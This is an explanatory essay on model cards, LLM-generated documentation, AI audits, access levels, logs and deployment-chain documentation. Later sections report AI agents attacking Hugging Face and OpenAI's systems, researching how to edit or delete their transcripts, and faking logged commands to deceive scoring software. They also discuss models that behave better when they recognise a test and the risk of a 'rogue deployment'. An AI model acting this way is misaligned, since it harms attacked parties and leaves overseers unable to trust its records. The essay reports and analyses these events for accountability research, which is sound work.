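Readers have to understand a card before it can influence them. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. Each first explored an existing Hugging Face card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier, and one mistook the dataset for the model. This was partly because the information was split between two cards, one for the original model and one for the adapted version.

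The analysts then tried an interactive card with plainer language. They could type their own sentences, dispute the model's label, upload data and compare performance across groups of people, with a warning when a group had too few examples. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Some of the features they liked, such as summaries, definitions and warnings, would work just as well in an ordinary written card.

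The interactive card did much less for responsible use. Only four analysts thought its ethically difficult examples could stimulate discussion. One asked how a reader was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another read "bias" as a technical term for a fault in fitting a model to data, unrelated to discrimination. Mitchell and colleagues had strongly emphasized these parts of the card.

The analysts all saw the standard card first, so some of their preference for the interactive one may come from practice. Their failures on the standard card are more convincing evidence because practice can't explain them. But Crisan and colleagues measured understanding and opinions, and none of the analysts had to choose between models or deploy one.

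### Newer experiments on readers

Later experiments have been larger, but neither of the two most relevant ones tested a full model card. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card with a long report, both covering the risks and benefits of a use of AI, in a study of 235 people (developers, compliance experts and ordinary people). On average, all three groups finished their tasks faster and did them better with the card. The difference in usability ratings was largest among ordinary people, who gave the card 63 out of 100 and the report 49. This supports putting a short summary at the front of a system card, as OpenAI does, but it does not show whether readers of either document would make safer decisions.

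*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that disclosure can change a choice. In the study, 365 people chose between a small and a large language model. The share choosing the small one was 4.7 per cent without information about energy use and 39.3 per cent with it. Participants who received this information saw one relevant fact as they chose, whereas someone reading a system card may have to search hundreds of pages for it. A hosting service could try the same with safety, for instance by displaying a model's error rates for different groups next to the download button. However, people may respond less to an error rate than to an energy figure, especially if the errors affect other people.

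### Adding cards to 42 models

Only one of these studies, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), changed the documentation of real models and observed what their users did. It began by analysing 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. These covered about 43 per cent of the models there in October 2022, and those models received 90.5 per cent of all downloads. This doesn't show that cards attract users, because the developer of a popular model has more reason to write one. Most cards also lacked the sections that matter for safety: only 17.4 per cent had one on limitations and 15.4 per cent one on evaluation, compared with 74.3 per cent for training.

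To separate the effect of a model card from the effect of a model's popularity, the researchers chose 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

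The team uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the control group, so these cards had no visible effect. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 per cent), while the control group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very persuasive, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November in 2022, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control group was meant to account for such events. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could explain much of the difference between batches. The experiment suggests that a good card can increase downloads, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much.

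Even a dependable increase in downloads would be weak evidence of responsible use, because a download count doesn't show whether the person read the card, understood the model's limits or used it for a suitable purpose. The new cards may have only made the models easier to find or run. A good card should also deter some users. If a hospital reads that a model is unsuitable for diagnosis and looks elsewhere, the card has prevented an unsuitable use and reduced downloads. A better measure would be the share of users whose purpose fits the documented limits, which can't be calculated from Hugging Face's download figures.

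The experiment also says nothing about the first claim, because the models' developers did not write the cards.

### Cards written by a language model

Language models can now draft a card from a model's files in minutes, so someone other than the developer can produce one. This could greatly increase coverage. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67 per cent of models on Hugging Face had a card, which left more than 600,000 without one. Writing the missing cards by hand would take about 400,000 hours at 40 minutes each.

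Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested this on 48 Hugging Face models that already had detailed cards. They removed the cards and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and the models' research papers, if any. Gemini had to fill in a version of the 2018 template, cite a source for every statement, and write "Insufficient information" where it found nothing to use.

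Of the 48 generated cards, 26 were entirely correct. Each of the other 22 had one to three incorrect subsections out of more than 30. About 60 per cent of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size or training setting. Another 23 per cent were guesses that the sources did not support. Toma and colleagues describe most of the errors as minor. That is fair in terms of how much text was wrong, but whether an error matters depends on who relies on it, which the study did not measure.

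The accuracy figures also depend on language models' verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each subsection, and GPT-5 settled disagreements, so one of the two main judges was checking its own work. Because nobody verified the verdicts by hand, the true number of errors could be higher or lower.

The blanks the generator left matter at least as much as its errors. The table compares the developers' own cards with the generated ones. For the 26 models that had a research paper, the last column shows the results when the researchers withheld that paper.

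| Subsection | Empty in developers' cards (of 48) | Empty in generated cards (of 48) | Empty when the paper was withheld (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Preparation of test data | 36 | 20 | 23 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 | 26 |

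The generator found useful material that developers had published elsewhere and left out of their cards, particularly on how they prepared their test data. It found much less on caveats and recommendations, which often come from a developer's experience with the model. It also depended heavily on the research paper. Models without a card are probably also less likely to have a paper, so the generator may perform worst on the models that need it most.

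Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They compared cards generated by ten language models from 2,541 sets of documents about models or datasets. The language models did well on basic details but poorly on ethical considerations, where the sources contained little. The best one still omitted about a fifth of the expected entries for models, and giving it extra sources barely helped. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review, and warn that errors could lead to misplaced trust.

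### Coverage against reflection

A generator can restate existing evidence, but it can't report the results of a test that nobody ran. If nobody had tested the comment filter described earlier on harmless remarks about identity groups, a generator couldn't have found the bias by reading the filter's files. Newer language models will probably copy dataset sizes more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but they will have the same limit. An AI agent could run the missing test itself, but it would then be evaluating the model as well as documenting it, and someone would still have to decide which groups and errors matter.

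A generator may also fill the gap with reassuring prose. Toma and colleagues built a second tool meant only to rearrange existing cards into the standard template, but it added unsupported material to the ethics section in 15 of 48 cards. In ten cards it copied the template's own description of what the section should contain, and for one DeepSeek model it added broad claims about safety practices that the original card did not make. A reader could easily think the developer had made such claims.

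How much reflection is lost when software generates a model card depends on whether the developer would otherwise have written one. If a volunteer uploaded a model years ago and will never document it, no reflection is lost, and a generated card may tell users the model's licence and training data. More reflection could be lost when a company is about to release a new model, and Gebru and colleagues' objection to automating datasheets applies in that case too. In an early example of such automation, Liang and colleagues found that software had written about 85 per cent of the environmental sections in their sample. This gave users carbon figures they would otherwise not have had, but developers could publish the figures without thinking about them.

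It makes sense for software to fill in facts such as the licence, architecture and training settings, and for the developer to write the intended uses, limits and ethical considerations. This also matters for accountability, because a statement of intended use is valuable partly as a commitment by the developer. If a language model infers the intended use from a research paper, nobody has made that commitment until the developer reads and adopts the statement.

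### Harm after deployment

These experiments measured what people wrote, understood, preferred, chose or downloaded, but not whether cards reduce harm after deployment. Most used short documents, and none tested whether a 300-page system card changes how a deployer configures a chatbot or whether a user trusts its answers.

It is also uncertain whether the risks that developers list match how their models behave, and what the people who build on those models think of such warnings. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) calls for research into both questions. If the listed risks are the wrong ones, a deployer could follow a card carefully and still cause harm.

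Liang and colleagues want larger randomised studies that look beyond downloads. A useful study might give some deployers a detailed card and others a minimal one, then follow the products they build. The researchers could count how often each group used the model outside its limits, ran its own tests before launch, or had to correct harmful answers afterwards. This would be difficult, because serious harms are rare and deployers would have to share their records. It is a reasonable hypothesis that model cards make deployed systems safer, but so far there is very little direct evidence for or against it.

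## Can outsiders check what a card says?

Deployers who follow a model card carefully still depend on its accuracy, and most of its figures come from the company that sells the model. To check a figure, an outsider needs to know how the company produced it and usually needs some access to the system, both of which the company controls.

### From a claim to its evidence

Suppose a developer writes in a card that its system "refuses harmful requests in 99% of cases". Nobody can check that sentence on its own, because it could describe almost any test. The developer makes it checkable by connecting it to the following (all the details are invented):

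1. A version. The developer tested version 4.2, with the instructions and filters that customers get.
2. A test. Staff wrote 1,000 requests for help with crimes and sent each one once.
3. Raw results. The developer kept all 1,000 replies in full.
4. A scoring rule. A second language model read each reply and counted it as a refusal if it gave no usable help. It counted 990.
5. An uncertainty estimate. If the 1,000 requests are a fair sample of similar ones, the true refusal rate probably lies between 98.2 and 99.5 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

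An independent tester can now send the same requests to version 4.2 and repeat the count. The system may word its replies differently each time, so a second count of 985 would not be surprising, but a count of 940 would mean something in the developer's description is wrong. An outsider who accepts the count can still read the replies, apply a stricter scoring rule or argue that the requests were too easy.

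Uncertainty estimates matter most when people compare systems. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, with an uncertainty interval of 74 to 89 per cent. A rival that gets 87 right may therefore be no better.

The five items leave out some details that an auditor would also need.

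| What the auditor needs | Why the 99% depends on it |
|---|---|
| The requests and their source | Blunt requests written by staff are easier to refuse than disguised ones that real users have tried |
| The number of requests, and of attempts at each | A single attempt doesn't show what a persistent user could get |
| The sampling settings | More random word choice can produce harmful replies that a cautious setting never would |
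| The safeguards in place | A filter may have blocked requests that the model would have answered |
| The grading rule, and who applied it | A reply that refuses and then gives half the instructions could count either way |
| The grader's errors | A grader that misses harmful replies makes the system look safer |
| Whether the public version is the tested one | The developer may have changed the model or the filter before release |

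The number of times each request was tried can change what the claim means. Ten failures in 1,000 requests could mean that ten requests always get a harmful answer and the other 990 never do. It could also mean that every request has a 1 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt. In the second case, someone who repeats any request 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99^100). Testing each request once can't distinguish these cases, but repeating each request would.

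Grading errors matter just as much. ISED warns that a language model that counts refusals may make systematic mistakes, and recommends that people check some of its verdicts. Suppose an auditor reads 200 of the 990 supposed refusals and finds four that begin with an apology and then give the instructions anyway. At that rate, the grader missed about 20 failures on top of the ten it caught. The refusal rate is then about 97 per cent, and harmful answers are three times as common as the card implies. This correction is rough, because with a sample of 200 the grader could plausibly have missed anywhere from 8 to 50 failures.

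### How much of the evidence developers publish

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat a test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 tests. They checked for a few basic settings, mainly how random the model's word choice was and how long its reply could be. At least one of these was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and measure. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported results for the same model on the same test. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

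Some of these gaps may come from the study's collection method, since software gathered many of the results and could miss a setting that a developer mentions only in prose. The finding on repetition is less open to this doubt. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second measurement. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold. The threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these disagreements may mean little. But when the settings are missing, a reader can't tell whether two results differ because of chance, a different set-up or a mistake.

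Researchers have proposed a standard for one especially sensitive kind of test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society about what developers should report when they test a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria, or 23 if alternatives count once, in six groups:

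- Relevance: the danger that the test concerns, the results that would confirm it or rule it out, and an example question with an answer.
- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, where the grading rules came from, who or what applied them, and how well graders agreed.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the techniques the testers used to get the best performance from the model.
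- Performance: representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Comparison: how human experts did on the same test, or another reference point if that isn't feasible.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions about the near future, the time that staff had to study the results before release, and notable disagreements.

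Developers can't safely publish everything about a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard therefore lets them show the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a national safety institute, and print its statement in the report. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by describing a poor test perfectly.

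*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full, but no single report came close to that total. Counting criteria met at least in part, OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

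Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test with one right answer per question, and both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version that required the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. A reader who saw only OpenAI's results would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI was hardly hiding anything, since it had stated which version it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

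All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. They contained no example questions, no full account of how the testers had elicited the model's best performance, and no statement of what specific result would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether these required simple facts or detailed planning.

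These reports appeared before the standard did, and the companies have since replaced all three models, so the scores don't describe current practice. All three scorers had also helped write the standard, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Governments are working on broader guidance. The US standards agency NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus among national institutes on automated tests and has published its own draft of best practices for comment.

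### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

A company's own staff can see everything that its reports leave out. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a paper whose authors include Mitchell and Gebru, designed an internal audit for the period before release. They illustrate it with two invented customers, one that wants a photo booth to take a picture when people smile, and one that wants software to screen for child abuse. The audit has five stages:

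1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for, who could suffer from it, and which of the company's stated principles apply.
2. Mapping. They record who built which part, interview the staff and list the ways in which the product could fail. A false alarm from the child-abuse software could break up a family, and a missed case could cost a child's life.
3. Collecting documents. They check that the engineers have produced the records the audit needs, including a model card and a datasheet. For the photo booth they use the 2018 card for the smile detector, and notice that someone might mistake a smile for happiness.
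4. Testing. They try to make the system fail, concentrating on the worst items in their list, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. Auditors and engineers compare the results with the company's principles and agree on changes. The photo booth might go ahead after more training on under-represented faces. The company might cancel the child-abuse software.

The company keeps its audit documents in a design history file, an idea that Raji and colleagues took from medical device makers, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. The model card is only one document in the file. Someone who reads only the published card can't see which risks the auditors listed, which tests they decided against, or whether a manager overruled them.

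Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. A company can instead commission an outside firm, which creates some distance, but a firm that depends on its clients' goodwill has a reason to please them. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) also considers a government agency, an industry body funded by its members, a non-profit organisation and an international organisation as possible auditors. It leaves the choice open, partly because the institutions are still forming. An independent auditor may also start an audit without asking the company, as Facchini did when he tested language models on startup founders.

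Mökander and colleagues want outsiders to examine the developer, the model and the products built on it. A governance audit covers how the developer's organisation works, including who is responsible for what and whether it keeps proper records. Auditors need to read internal papers and question staff to do this. A model audit tests the trained model before anyone builds a product on it, for example for truthfulness and for leaks of personal data. In an application audit, auditors check whether a product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use, then track the product's effects on people after launch. They can often do this using only queries and public documents.

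All three kinds of audit could find something wrong with the 99 per cent claim. A governance audit might reveal that nobody at the company checks that it ships the same filters it tested. A model audit might show that the model refuses only 80 per cent of the requests without its filters. An application audit might find a homework app whose maker had switched the filters off. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory and use application audits more selectively. This is practical because there are so many products, but it would leave out many systems like Air Canada's chatbot, whose error about fares only an application audit would have caught.

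Checking the paperwork is far cheaper than any of these audits. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model compares a detailed model card with five laws and policies in under two minutes, for about $3. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of experts. The tool can help a small team find gaps in its plans, but it never runs the system, so it can't test whether the card's figures are true. Regulators may often have the same problem, since Yang and colleagues note that most regulatory audits of AI systems rely mainly on documents.

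### What each level of access can establish

What an auditor can find out depends heavily on what the company allows. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare several levels of access. With query access ("black-box"), an auditor can only send requests and read replies. With internal access ("white-box"), the auditor can study the trained network itself and retrain it. Access to company records ("outside-the-box") covers training data, code, internal test results and details of deployment. For the 99 per cent claim, they would allow roughly the following:

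| Access | What the auditor could establish | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The refusal rate for the auditor's own requests, and examples of failures | Whether the model or a filter refused; failures that nobody thought to look for |
| Internal | Whether refusals survive much stronger attacks, and whether the model keeps dangerous knowledge that it normally withholds | What the developer knew, and why it made its choices |
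| Company records | Whether the test requests were in the training data, and whether other internal tests went worse | How the system behaves today, unless the auditor can also run it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Query access may also be the most relevant kind for checking a claim about how often a product refuses, since people use the product with its filters on. However, a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none.

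Internal access reduces this weakness without removing it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. With query access, an auditor can only look for flattery in the model's replies. Internal access could also let the auditor test whether the signals inside the network differ at all between conservative and liberal users. If they didn't, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to please them, though the techniques for reading these signals are imperfect. Retraining is more straightforward, and researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. That matters a good deal if customers can retrain the model or someone steals it, and less if people can only use it through a guarded website.

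Company records help an auditor find the causes of a model's problems. They may show that an unrepresentative group produced the training data, or that the developer saw a problem in testing and released the model anyway. Casper and colleagues count a model card as a form of access to these records, but a less informative one than full documentation of training and testing.

Companies object that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyse the model remotely without copying it, or in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They argue that the remaining risk would be similar to the risk from the company's own employees. This seems plausible, at least for a small number of vetted auditors. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it argued that there would always be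 better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. That is partly right, because a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, but the argument doesn't rule out access to the trained network, its data or internal test results.

Readers learn little from the label "independently audited" unless they know what the auditor could see. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard record of the circumstances of each audit, to accompany the model card.

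### When a repeated test misleads

Even an auditor with good access can repeat a test exactly and get a misleading result. If the developer publishes its 1,000 requests so that others can use them, they may end up in the training data of later models. A model could then learn to refuse those requests and still answer slightly different ones. ISED recommends keeping a large part of any test set private, preferably with an impartial third party. If a system refused 99 per cent of the published requests but only 93 per cent of comparable private ones, the published figure would probably be higher partly because the system had trained on those requests. However, outsiders can't inspect the private requests and have to trust whoever keeps them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted test data to be public so that anyone could check a card, but publishing a language system's test data can now make the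 test invalid. The developer could remove some of the doubt about its results by reporting how much its training data overlapped with its tests, but none of the companies in the 2025 Transparency Index did so adequately.

A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning for the AI industry. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, whereas a language model might behave better in tests without anyone intending it. Apollo Research had this worry about its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that one advantage of queries is that their results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, but this guarantee doesn't hold for a model that can recognise an audit. More trials don't help, because the model may recognise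 all of them. Auditors can read the model's reasoning or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, but both require more than query access. A model that can control its visible reasoning may also reveal little in it.

Changes after release cause a more ordinary problem. Suppose a developer reports 99 per cent for a system in June, and an auditor measures 95 per cent in December. As with the model that Facchini tested twice, nobody outside the company would know for certain what caused the difference. Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by stating the exact version with every reply and keeping old versions available to auditors for a while. Mökander and colleagues also want some audits to continue after release, because the results of a single audit soon go out of date.

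### Auditors who depend on the company

Outside testers have found things that developers' own tests did not. For example, Astra attacked outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises but not in OpenAI's own test. The institute used a different set-up, and much of the value of a second tester comes from such differences.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, has had much deeper access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents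 running on its own without people knowing. Public model cards would have given readers little basis for reaching or disputing that conclusion.

Such access depends on an invitation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The visit was meant to last two days, but the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, and later pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a fuller set, so they spent six days there in all and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have had considerably worse evidence.

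OpenAI also set limits on the investigation, including the dates it covered. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was out of scope, as were the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to models. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

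METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its main conclusions. The admission makes METR easier to trust, but any auditor that a company can decline to invite back would face the same pressure. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that only some developers let outsiders test models before release. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about the company's reaction.

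### Logs and incident records

A developer writes a card before most people have used the system, so the card's figures are forecasts based on tests. They don't show what the system told a particular person. If users send a million harmful requests in a month, a 99 per cent refusal rate leaves 10,000 harmful replies. Finding out what those replies contained, or whether anyone acted on them, requires records from actual use.

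A useful log records the request, the reply, the time, and the system's exact version and instructions. It also records any filter results, the documents the system retrieved and what it did with any tools. With these details an auditor can rerun a disputed request under the same conditions, or work out which part of the system failed. To check the card itself, an auditor could take a random sample of real requests from the logs, have people grade the replies, and compare the result with the published 99 per cent. If the two differ widely, the test requests were probably unlike the real ones, or the system has changed.

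Logs don't identify harm on their own, because a false statement about fares looks much like a true one until someone checks it. An incident record starts from a known failure and adds what the log lacks, such as who reported the problem, whom it harmed, what caused it and what the company changed. Makers of medical devices watch for safety problems after a product goes on sale and keep updating their risk analysis, a practice Raji and colleagues treat as an example to follow. Mökander and colleagues suggest that developers should use logs from products in use to revise their model cards. For the invented system, the developer might add to the card that people had got past the refusals by asking in another language, and that version 4.3 corrected this.

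The records also have to be reliable. METR found that some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. To deceive the software that would score their work, the agents made it look as if they had run different commands. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained such falsifications, all small. The data also missed a small part of the agents' communication. A company that wants its logs to count as evidence should therefore keep the record of an agent's actions where the agent cannot alter it. Tampering is much less of a concern for a simple chatbot without tools, where the likelier problem is that the company deletes the log or never kept one.

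Keeping every conversation would create privacy problems, because conversations with language systems can include medical, legal and family matters. A company could delete most conversations after a fixed period, keep those that someone has complained about, and let users download their own with the version number attached. Auditors who need to read users' conversations could do so under confidentiality rules, as financial auditors do with clients' accounts.

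The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to have more than logs. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A customer disputing a refund may need only one conversation and the version of the system that produced it, provided that the company still has them when the complaint arrives and someone can make it hand them over.

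## Who documents a system built on another company's model?

Often one organisation trains a model and another holds the records of its conversations. A chatbot may combine one company's model, a second company's changes and a third organisation's documents, which is an everyday case of the problem of many hands. The first company's model card covers only that company's model, and some of the card's statements stop being true once others change the model.

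### One housing chatbot, three organisations

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A software firm fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller dataset of 40,000 questions and answers about renting, all in English. A housing charity then writes instructions for the firm's version, connects it to 600 pages of the charity's own guidance and offers it to tenants as an advice chatbot.

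| Statement in the developer's card | Does it hold for the chatbot? | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The training data came from public web pages up to June 2025 | Yes, but it leaves out the firm's examples and the charity's guidance | Each organisation, for its own part |
| The model refuses 99% of harmful requests | Unknown, because further training can weaken refusals and new instructions can change them again | The firm for its version, the charity for the chatbot |
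| The model works in 12 languages | Doubtful, after further training only in English | The charity, which knows what its tenants speak |
| The model gets 92% of general-knowledge questions right | Perhaps, but this says little about tenancy law | The charity's housing advisers, who can mark the answers |
| Nobody should rely on the model for legal advice without a professional's review | Yes, and the chatbot may be going against it | The charity, which decides whether an adviser checks the replies |

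Suppose the chatbot tells a tenant that her landlord can evict her with two weeks' notice, when the law requires two months. The developer has never seen the charity's guidance and can't explain the answer. The charity should look first, because it can check whether an old leaflet among the 600 pages gave the wrong period. If the leaflets are all correct, the error may have come from the firm's 40,000 examples, which the charity can't examine unless the firm publishes or shares them.

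Firms in the middle of the chain tend to write less than the original developers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compares adapted models on Hugging Face with the models they came from. The original models' cards were about twice as long on average, and about 30 per cent of the adapted models' cards contained a phrase showing that software had generated some of the text. A short card would be fine if it linked to the original and recorded what had changed, since the original card can't cover later changes. A generated template may not explain those changes.

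### Documents for the finished product

Several researchers have proposed documents that start from the use of a system instead of the model. *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) presents one designed with European Commission policy experts. The card records the context of use, the people who use the system or are affected by it, the area of application and foreseeable misuse, next to a diagram of who does what. None of the seven earlier formats the paper compares, including the 2018 model card, covered the type of product or whether the product had a safety function.

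Hupont and colleagues' main example is a phone app that describes a blind person's surroundings. If the app also recognises friends' faces, it enters an area that EU law treats as high-risk, and its maker could avoid this by removing that function. The card for a face-recognition model would not show this, because the classification depends on the product. For the housing chatbot, foreseeable misuse would include a tenant treating a reply as a lawyer's opinion. Hupont and colleagues tested the format on 11 scientists who contribute to EU digital policy, so there is little evidence that a small charity would find it easy to use.

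*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) usefully expands the description of a use by having the deployer describe how things worked before AI, look up earlier incidents in similar uses, and consider how to involve people the system might affect. The charity would have to describe the telephone advice line that the chatbot supplements, and its search for incidents would probably turn up Air Canada's experience. *AI Cards* (2024) proposes recording a particular use in two forms, one for people and one that software can read.

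All of this can be written before launch, but a chatbot's faults often appear later. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the open-source software company Red Hat, therefore proposes a "hazard-aware" system card that the deployer keeps updating. The card describes how the system's parts fit together and lists the exact model versions, the safeguards, and each known hazard with its fix.

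In one invented example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The chatbot's team gives the fault an identification number, makes a safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names, and adds an instruction to defer to medical professionals. It then publishes version 1.3 of its card, listing the date, the fault and both changes. The underlying model stays the same, so its developer would have had nothing to add to the model's card.

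Sidhpurwala and colleagues also point out that the risk in a system that searches documents often depends less on the model than on who can access the database, what else is connected to it, and what the system stores. If the housing charity kept caseworkers' notes in the same database as its public guidance, the chatbot might reveal one tenant's debts to another, a problem that testing the model alone would not find.

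Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to generate most of the card each time the deployer updates the system, because engineers may resent the extra work. This should work well for version numbers and settings, but a person still has to notice a hazard and judge whether the fix is good enough. The hazard numbering also has a weakness, because each organisation would issue its own numbers until a central body exists. Sidhpurwala's team admits that this could cause overlaps and confusion.

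*Policy Cards* (2025) argues that existing documents describe a system without stating how it must behave. It proposes a policy card containing the deployer's rules, in a form that software can apply, and the evidence the system must keep. The charity might require the system to transfer any tenant facing eviction within a week to a human adviser and to log each transfer. An auditor could then compare the log with the rule.

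### Two records from real products

The British government has published a record for a chatbot much like the charity's. *GOV.UK Chat*, issued in October 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers a test version that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to answer questions from content on the government's website. The record includes the post of the senior official responsible and the model's full version number. According to the record, the system searched about 100,000 pages, after staff filtered out document types likely to contain personal data, and a second check by a language model screened each reply. The government keeps questions and answers for 12 months, which is long enough to investigate most complaints.

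The record is much weaker on results. It describes automated scoring, manual marking and attempts to provoke failures, but gives no scores, and the test questions are not public. DSIT states that the chatbot was beating "industry standards" for accuracy but does not name them. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), a government blog post published in March 2026, reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest test to 90 per cent. The post attributes the rise to both the team's own work and better underlying models. Anthropic could not have published either figure, because both depend on the government's pages and on how well the system searches them. The team could measure them because, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it tested the whole system as well as its separate components.

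Under "Appeals and review", DSIT states only that the tool makes no decisions. Moffatt lost money by believing Air Canada's chatbot, which made no decisions either. Someone who misses a tax deadline because of a wrong answer needs to know where to complain, and a contact address for the team does not fully meet that need.

Microsoft (2026) publishes an "application card" for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The card refers readers to those companies' documents for training data and some known limitations, which is reasonable, since Microsoft didn't train the models. But it names the models only as examples, so a reader can't tell which one produced a given reply. Microsoft lists the kinds of test it ran on the finished product and describes what good and bad results look like, but doesn't report the results.

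The same card passes considerable responsibility to customers. It lists housing as a sensitive domain that requires particular care, and tells deployers to make sure that affected people can understand decisions and appeal against them. A housing association that followed this advice would still have to run its own tests to judge the risk, because Microsoft provides no error rates.

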